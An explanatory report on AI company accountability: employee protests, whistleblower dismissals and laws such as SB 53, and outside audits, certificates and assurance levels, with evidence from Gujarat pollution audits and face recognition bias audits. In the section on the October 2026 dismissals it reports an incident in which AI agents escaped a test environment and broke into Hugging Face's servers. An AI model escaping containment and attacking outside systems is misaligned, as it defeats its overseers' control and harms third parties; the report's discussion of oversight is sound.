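The best-known collective protest at an AI company was over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to help, and many employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. That April, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They wanted him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More employees signed later, and about a dozen resigned.

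At the start of June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Days later, Pichai published the company's AI principles, which listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. This was less than the employees had asked for. Google did not cancel the existing contract, and Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

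The protest still changed a business decision, which few of the structures in earlier sections can be shown to have done. However, the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. The principles also affected Google's decision in October 2018 to withdraw from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google withdrew partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the principles, although it also lacked some of the required certifications.

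Google's position then shifted while the pledge was still in place, and in 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's replacement cloud contract. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google offices over Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people. It said all of them had been directly involved in disrupting its offices, but the organisers said some had only been standing nearby.

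In February 2025 Google removed the list of banned applications. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they don't rule out weapons.

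The pledge had lasted six years and eight months. Employees had won it when Google was competing hard for engineers and the Maven contract was small compared with the cost of losing them. But the protest gave employees no say in later changes to the principles, and nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge. A second protest of the same size might have saved the pledge, or Google might have responded as it did in 2024.

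### OpenAI's exit terms

A company can also make it expensive for former employees to speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

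Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. The company removed it from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not enforce the promises they had signed, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, gave OpenAI credit for this but warned in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages".

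That June, Hilton, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because they protect reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. They asked AI companies to drop non-disparagement terms, tolerate open criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and refrain from retaliating against people who went public after the other routes had failed.

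OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns. The hotline met only part of the second request, because a company hotline does not take reports to a regulator.

Members of Congress pressed the company further that summer. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict non-retaliation policies and channels for whistleblowers, and asked whether it followed the same rules. In another, from Senator Warren's office, they asked about OpenAI's whistleblower protections because its public comments didn't match reports of its actions. Whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements could deter staff from reporting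 concerns to the government.

The change in terms helped people who had already left. In 2025, Hilton and Kokotajlo joined other former employees in a court brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit roots, Fortune reported. Under the old terms, anyone who had signed the exit papers would have risked losing shares by joining the brief. But the change didn't protect current employees, who could still lose their jobs for speaking out.

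### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of a July incident in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

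OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. It also described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

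The researchers gave their account in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Korbak said the company had told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time.

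Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, so that humans can follow what they are doing, for example by reading their written reasoning. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. The letter says she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information about OpenAI's models to a news site, and say nobody asked them about a board-level memo mentioned in staff rumours.

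Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers' explanations are detailed, but they chose which allegations to answer. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information. The three may also have broken a rule, but in a way the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. An independent investigator could test this by checking how OpenAI had treated other employees who did similar things.

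The dismissals can discourage other employees from working with outsiders, whatever the reason for them. Staff who know only that three colleagues lost their jobs after working closely with outsiders can't tell whether the offence was something specific, such as selling secrets, or the contact itself, so they may avoid outsiders. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three.

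They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving auditors less access. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI responded that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models, and he sent it to the board after a serious security incident. According to his account in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI #8*, HR gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI denied that it dismissed him for this.

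A former xAI engineer has made a similar complaint in a California lawsuit, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He says the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. A court can order a company to hand over internal messages, so a lawsuit may show why an employee was fired when the public can't tell from the two sides' conflicting statements.

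### Whether to leave

Other employees left by choice that autumn. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote in a post (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), but stayed at the company.

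By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

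One reason to leave is that safety researchers help a company even when it ignores their advice, because they make its products more useful and their presence reassures customers and regulators. Those who leave can also speak more freely, and people listen to them. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, and the speaker of New York's city council asked him to testify at a hearing on AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the post with getting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate to support one bill. That may overstate the post's effect, since the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed politicians.

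The main argument for staying is access. Employees see test results before the public does, and somebody inside has to answer an outside evaluator's questions. If the most worried people leave, their replacements may be less willing to object. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed urged their former colleagues to keep holding the company to its mission, and did not tell them to leave.

The number of employees who act together probably matters more than either argument allows. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in November 2023, and the board reversed its decision within days. A company can absorb a few resignations a month much more easily. Employees who stay can at least act together. The dismissed researchers' letter mentions a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which 394 OpenAI employees signed. People considering resignation might achieve more by jointly threatening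 to leave over a specific demand, such as restoring a deleted safeguard, than by leaving one at a time. So far there is little sign that the autumn's resignations changed a release at either company.

### Who the law protects

California's law on safety frameworks, SB 53, has also protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. The protection applies at companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It excludes contractors and covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model.

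These employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, a safety employee who reports that a team skipped a promised test may be reporting a breach of law. The Right to Warn signatories did not have this option in 2024.

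An employee who claims retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. This standard is demanding, and a company that gives its reasons only verbally may struggle to meet it.

European protection is broader. From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive, which protects people who report wrongdoing at work, to breaches of the Act.

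| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers | Workers of all kinds, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act |
| Whom they can tell | California's attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or fix the problem | The company's internal channel or a public authority |
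| Going public | Not among the protected routes | Protected if earlier reports brought no proper action in time, if the public is in imminent danger, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or be futile |

Neither law protects every objection to a broken promise. An engineer who objected to Google's removal of its weapons pledge would have no claim under SB 53, because the law doesn't prohibit companies from changing their principles. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees for reporting a danger to METR. An engineer in San Francisco may be able to send a report to the EU, but European law might offer little help if an American employer fires them for it.

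Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees in general if they report to a government agency or a manager what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. An engineer who reports that a hiring model illegally discriminates could therefore be protected even where SB 53 does not apply. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Since Anthropic's stock market debut, this could cover its employees if they report false statements to investors about safety.

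The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the United States who report dangers from AI to the government or inside the company, even if no specific law forbids the conduct they report. It would also stop companies from using contracts to take these protections away. None of the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI more generally had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*.

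### Do employees use these channels?

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company doesn't have to show it to that person. Giving directors these reports could help with the problem Helen Toner described at OpenAI, where the board depended on the chief executive for information about safety.

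Very little evidence exists yet about how often employees use these channels. A hotline might receive no reports because the company is careful or because staff don't trust the hotline. Successful reports may also never become public, for example when one leads a safety team to quietly delay a launch.

In a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes public warnings from current and former OpenAI employees about the risk of an irreversible loss of control. It also accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If OpenAI did answer the subpoenas that way, the state has good reason to want reports from employees.

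From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual, anonymized summary of reports from employees covered by SB 53. These summaries will give the first official figures on how many safety staff took a concern to the state, but they won't count staff who told a manager and got what they wanted, or those who said nothing.

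## What do outside audits and certificates check?

An employee can report a skipped safety test only after noticing it, and may lose their job for reporting it. Outside auditors can look for skipped tests without waiting for an employee to come forward. Their findings depend on what they examine, and people use the word "audit" for very different kinds of checks.

### One claim, three checks

Suppose an AI developer says, "We test every model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before release." For this to be true and worth knowing, the company must check every model before launch with a test that can detect the ability. Customers would probably also assume that a bad result can stop the launch, although the company hasn't said so.

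In a model evaluation, outside specialists give hacking tasks to a model and count how many it completes. This is the most direct evidence about danger, but it covers only the model they were given. The results can't show whether or when the company ran its own test. The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software also check a product.

An auditor certifying a management system examines how the company handles AI risks in general. The auditor might look for a written procedure that requires the hacking test, a person responsible for it, and records of past results. This could reveal that nobody ran the test, but not that the test was too easy.

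Auditors examining the whole organisation would start from a list of all the company's models, including those that only its staff use. Like internal auditors, they would question staff and compare records with launch dates. They would also rerun some of the company's tests.

| Part of the claim | Model evaluation | Management-system certificate | Audit of the whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test can detect the ability | Partly, if outsiders find something the company missed | No | Yes, if auditors examine and rerun the test |
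| The company ran the test | No | In the cases the auditor sampled | Yes, at least in the cases sampled |
| It tested every model | No | No, only that its procedure requires this | Only with full access to the company's records |
| It did so before release | No | In the cases the auditor sampled | Yes, at least in the cases sampled |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for auditing whole companies because an accurate finding about one model can give a false picture of its developer. Evaluators may see only the best-behaved of a company's models. The company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool after the test, so the result no longer describes the product people use. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions. A company may also guard its product well but store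 the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, where thieves can copy them and run the model without safeguards.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Several large AI companies hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and the United States, the standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

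The company first decides what its management system will cover. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the company must also identify its role, such as producing AI or only using it. An auditor then checks the design of the system, including the company's inventory of its AI and its assessments of how that AI could affect people. In a second stage, the auditor reads records and interviews staff to see whether they follow the procedures. These certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

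The auditor doesn't have to test a model, and the standard sets no score that a model must reach. It "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, which describes Google's own certificate. Two developers could therefore both qualify even if one tests its models on hundreds of hacking tasks and the other on ten. The standard doesn't specify tests because it has to suit both a hospital that buys a scheduling tool and a company that trains chatbots, and because no committee could keep a list of tests up to date for models that change every few months.

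CEPA lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders, but their certificates don't all cover the same things. Google's applies to its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Its description doesn't mention Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes a system that covers the company's consumer and business products and its models, whereas the company's information security certificates apply only to certain services for developers, businesses and schools.

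Announcements can make a certificate sound stronger than it is. The audit firm Schellman certified Anthropic's system for managing work such as testing and monitoring its AI. It did not verify how Claude behaves, though a hasty reader might think so from the announcement. Anthropic (2025) called the certificate "independent validation" of a framework that included "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The certificate also did not stop Anthropic from dropping, 13 months later, its promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. A standard for managing AI lets a company change its policies, provided it manages the change properly.

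Private firms, rather than ISO itself, inspect companies, and national accreditation bodies check those firms. In July 2025, six months after Anthropic announced its certificate, ISO (2025) published specific requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The certificate gives business customers useful evidence that a supplier has thought about AI risks. A separate European standard, published in July 2026, may soon carry more legal weight. Once the European Commission recognises that standard, providers of high-risk AI who follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the AI Act.

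### Four levels of assurance

Auditors in other industries state how much confidence their conclusions deserve. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier AI developers do the same, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, but the levels are a useful guide to which conclusions an audit can support.

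| Level | Length and scope | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | Feasibility, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, on one system | Answers from several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its practices | Possible, with a few early examples |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer, on one or more systems and wider company practices | Some of the inner workings of key systems, records of decisions and computing use, and staff in several departments | That the areas they sample are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
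| AAL-3, high | Years, on the whole company | Everything about all models, plus training data and internal messages about safety, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, on the whole company and its hardware | Tamper-evident records, computer chips and facilities, which several independent teams can inspect at short notice | Very little | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

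For the claim about cyberattacks, AAL-1 auditors could report that they spent three weeks with a model and found no sign that it could reliably help with new kinds of attack. At AAL-2, they could rerun the company's hacking tests and confirm that the company followed its release procedure for that model. They could also catch a company that had reported only its best results. But a company could still hide a model from them, so auditors would need AAL-3 to check that the claim holds for every model.

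Most outside assessments in 2025 did not reach AAL-1, the lowest level. Evaluators usually had the same access as ordinary customers and tested a model once, and developers had considerable influence over what the evaluators examined and published. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and say the most advanced developers should reach AAL-2 soon.

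Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Companies that spend billions on computing could afford any of these. The harder problem at the top two levels is showing that the company hasn't left anything out. To rule out a secret model, auditors would have to account for all of the company's computing power, using records that the company can't forge. Nobody yet has a dependable way to do this.

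Full access also creates a security risk, because anyone who can copy a model's weights can steal the model. One possible solution is a sealed computing environment where auditors can't take the weights and the company can't watch the tests. OpenMined, which develops software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Some of the institutions needed for AAL-3 are also missing. It requires several accredited auditors, a body that can inspect their work, and payment from someone other than the audited company.

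AAL-4 adds hardware checks, such as taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses like verifying an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat. The dates they give for both levels depended on large investments starting soon after January 2026.

Even a thorough audit can go out of date within days if the company changes its product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A three-year certificate suits a management system much better than it would suit a model.

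### A company audited against its own principles

Ethics principles are harder to audit than claims about testing because people disagree about what words such as "fair" require. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (Mökander and Floridi, 2022) is based on 12 months of observing the drug company AstraZeneca prepare for and undergo such an audit. AstraZeneca had published its principles in November 2020, which included promises that its AI would be fair, explainable and secure. A large professional services firm, unnamed in the study, carried out the audit in late 2021. Mökander and Floridi joined the meetings and interviewed 18 people.

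The auditors looked at how the company governed AI, then examined selected projects in more depth. They read documents and interviewed the people in charge, asking, for example, what evidence would show that a system was fair. They did not inspect code or datasets or test any models. One employee complained that the questions were only about assumptions and paperwork and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

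The audit prompted some changes in procedure before it began. Managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business units set up procedures so that they would have something to show. Mökander and Floridi did not measure whether any AI system became fairer or safer, or report how many projects fell short of the principles.

Deciding what to audit was difficult. Some managers and statisticians didn't want extra rules for methods they had used for years, and one manager insisted that the team was "not doing any AI projects", only large-scale analytics. AstraZeneca gave staff examples rather than a strict definition. The rules covered an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial, for instance, but not an ordinary statistical test. The examples helped individual teams but left the company without a full inventory of its AI. The auditors therefore relied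 on the business to choose projects for closer examination, so a unit could have hidden problems by putting forward only its best work.

AstraZeneca's structure caused further trouble because its units worked independently and understood risk differently. Researchers tended to think of harm to patients, while sales staff thought of money and contracts. When the audit took place, some parts of the company still hadn't heard of the document that explained the principles. Neither the company nor the auditors could fully see how outside suppliers had trained their systems. A company that applies its principles only to AI it builds itself can avoid them by outsourcing its riskiest projects.

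The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, even though it included no technical tests. AstraZeneca was also paying for Mökander's doctoral research. The university administered the money, and the study describes the audit's limits openly, but a company that expected to look bad might not have let researchers in. Frontier developers would probably find the inventory even harder to compile, because they constantly produce new versions of their models and use some of them only internally.

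### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most industries, the company under audit hires the auditor. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client, and one with a reputation for leniency may gain others. Audits can become lenient without bribery, because companies can ask around before they choose an auditor, and auditors can persuade themselves that a doubtful case is acceptable. Price competition makes this worse, since auditors who already know what result they will report can save money by skipping the measurements.

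Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors earn most of their income from a few large clients. Auditors who specialize in frontier AI could easily end up in that position, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Even evaluators who refuse payment need these companies' permission to test unreleased models, and may hesitate to publish findings that would put their future access at risk.

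The usual safeguards are rules about auditors' conduct. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. They also want a public-interest body to inspect auditors and, if necessary, withdraw their accreditation. Even with these measures, the company still chooses and pays its auditor unless someone else takes over one of those roles.

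### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when the required measurements cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

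In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept choosing their own auditors as before. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other plants and paid these auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay was higher for auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

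Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but engineers who checked found that 59 percent did. Auditors had reported most particle readings as just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Many audit firms worked in both groups at once and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing worse auditors with better ones. Their reported readings also jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But the experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would achieve alone.

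Plants with the reformed audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Capping the most extreme readings, some of which came from a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

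Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator treated violators. It rarely threatened to close plants or cut off their power for pollution just over the limit, but did so in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a strong reason to clean up, but gave the others little. By a tentative estimate, the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Two years may have been too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding.

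### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, is a closer parallel to ISO/IEC 42001 than the Gujarat audits, which measured pollution directly. It requires a company to have procedures but sets no limit on its emissions. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared about 3,000 American industrial facilities. Certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after adjustments for past emissions and compliance with the law. This is encouraging, since the standard requires outside audits but doesn't make companies publish the results.

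However, the facilities had chosen whether to seek certification, so part of the difference may be due to managers who had already decided to cut pollution. Aravind and Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 thoroughly had better environmental results than those that implemented it poorly. Both kinds held the same certificate, so a customer could not have used it to tell them apart.

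### How far this evidence applies to AI

The conflict of interest in Gujarat would exist in any audit that the audited company pays for. That includes the audits that six technology companies have promised the White House, for which they must hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters. The trial also gives reason not to rely on auditors' good character or on rules about how long they may serve, since Gujarat had such rules and its auditors still hid many violations.

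Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy for AI. There, a second engineer could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney with the same equipment. AI evaluators have no agreed unit for a model's ability to help hackers, and the company may have changed the model before a second team can test it. Developers could reduce this problem by keeping a frozen copy of each model for the second team. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, whereas few organisations can evaluate frontier models. Even so, developers could pay into a common fund and let a public body choose from the qualified auditors.

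Someone also has to act on an honest report. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, while a frontier developer that volunteers for an audit can often ignore the result or decline the next one. SB 53 binds the largest developers to their safety frameworks, so an accurate audit of those frameworks could lead to legal action, which is usually not true of an audit of a principle such as fairness.

The ISO 14001 research applies less well to AI, because it depended on emissions data that American facilities had to report whether or not they were certified. No comparable record exists of the harm each company's AI causes. Researchers could count how many developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but they would struggle to show whether those developers' models are any safer. They could start with something easier to observe, such as whether certified companies test their models before release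 more often than uncertified ones.

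## Does being audited change what a company does?

A company can leave a product's faults unfixed even after an auditor has described them accurately. Few researchers have checked what companies did after an audit. The best evidence concerns software that analyses faces and software that screens job applicants. Auditors measured bias in both, which AI companies' principles usually promise to avoid.

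### Naming companies in public

In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guess whether the person in a photo is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++, sold these products to developers to build into their own software, so Buolamwini and Gebru could run the tests as ordinary customers.

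Gender Shades tested products on photos of members of parliament, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. Other collections of test photos were much less balanced, and in some only about 5 percent of the people had darker skin. If a product gets a third of that group's photos wrong, its overall accuracy falls by less than two percentage points, so a company that looked only at the overall score could easily miss the problem.

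The researchers sent the three companies a version of their results that named no company on 19 December 2017. The New York Times reported the results, with the names, on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after the December notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the new versions in August 2018. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which the first audit had covered. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

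| Company | In the first audit? | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |

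All three named companies had improved their products, most of all for darker-skinned women, for whom the products had worked worst. IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but their 2018 results for darker-skinned women were similar to those of the named companies a year earlier.

This comparison suggests that the audit made a difference, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their products may also have been improving from an even worse start. Raji and Buolamwini also chose Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that the audit prompted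 the changes.

The founder of Kairos had written about the problem with evident concern and described a personal connection to it as a minority founder. Six months after the Times article, the company's product still misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. Kairos may have had less money than Microsoft to fix the problem, but the case suggests that the founder's concern was not enough to fix it.

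Several features of the audit probably made it effective. Because it named three competitors at once, any company that did nothing risked looking worse than its rivals. The researchers also gave the companies time to respond before publishing, as security researchers do when they find a software flaw. And the companies had a commercial reason to act, since a product that worked better for darker-skinned women was also more accurate overall. A company might respond very differently if fixing the problem meant giving up a profitable feature.

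The retest also showed that a claim by IBM was misleading. IBM had run its own version of the audit on its new product and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found a rate of 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers its product gave with at least 99 percent confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer.

The companies changed their products first and restricted sales later, in June 2020, during large protests in the United States against racism and police violence. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until Congress regulated it. Civil rights groups and politicians had cited Gender Shades in their campaigns for such limits. The audit helped make the case, but it had been published more than two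 years earlier, and the protests probably explain why all three companies acted in the same month.

### Problems nobody had audited

A company that improves its score on an audit may have fixed only what the auditors measured. To look for signs of this, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (*Saving Face*, 2020) tested products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019. No public audit had covered Clarifai. They used 20 photos each of 80 celebrities, who were divided equally among darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate each product was for its best group than for its worst.

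| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| Guessing age to within eight years | 29.5 | 29.1 | 11.2 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.9 | 6.7 | 10.5 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.0 | 9.8 | 3.0 |

Microsoft and Amazon had almost eliminated the gap in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. Amazon's result is especially useful because the company wasn't included in the first audit, did badly in the second, and released a new version after the second audit named it. The celebrity photos were different from the earlier test photos, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but Amazon's improvement fits the idea that companies act when an audit names them.

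Nobody had audited how well the products guessed age, and on that task Microsoft's and Amazon's were about 29 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group with the highest accuracy. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may give companies a reason to fix only the tasks that auditors test in public. This is plausible, but a lack of audits can't fully explain the gap, because Clarifai hadn't been audited on age either and its gap was less than half as large. Without an earlier test of age guessing, we also can't tell whether Microsoft and Amazon had improved.

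Software can also be good at guessing gender but bad at telling whether two photos show the same person, which matters much more when the police use it. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

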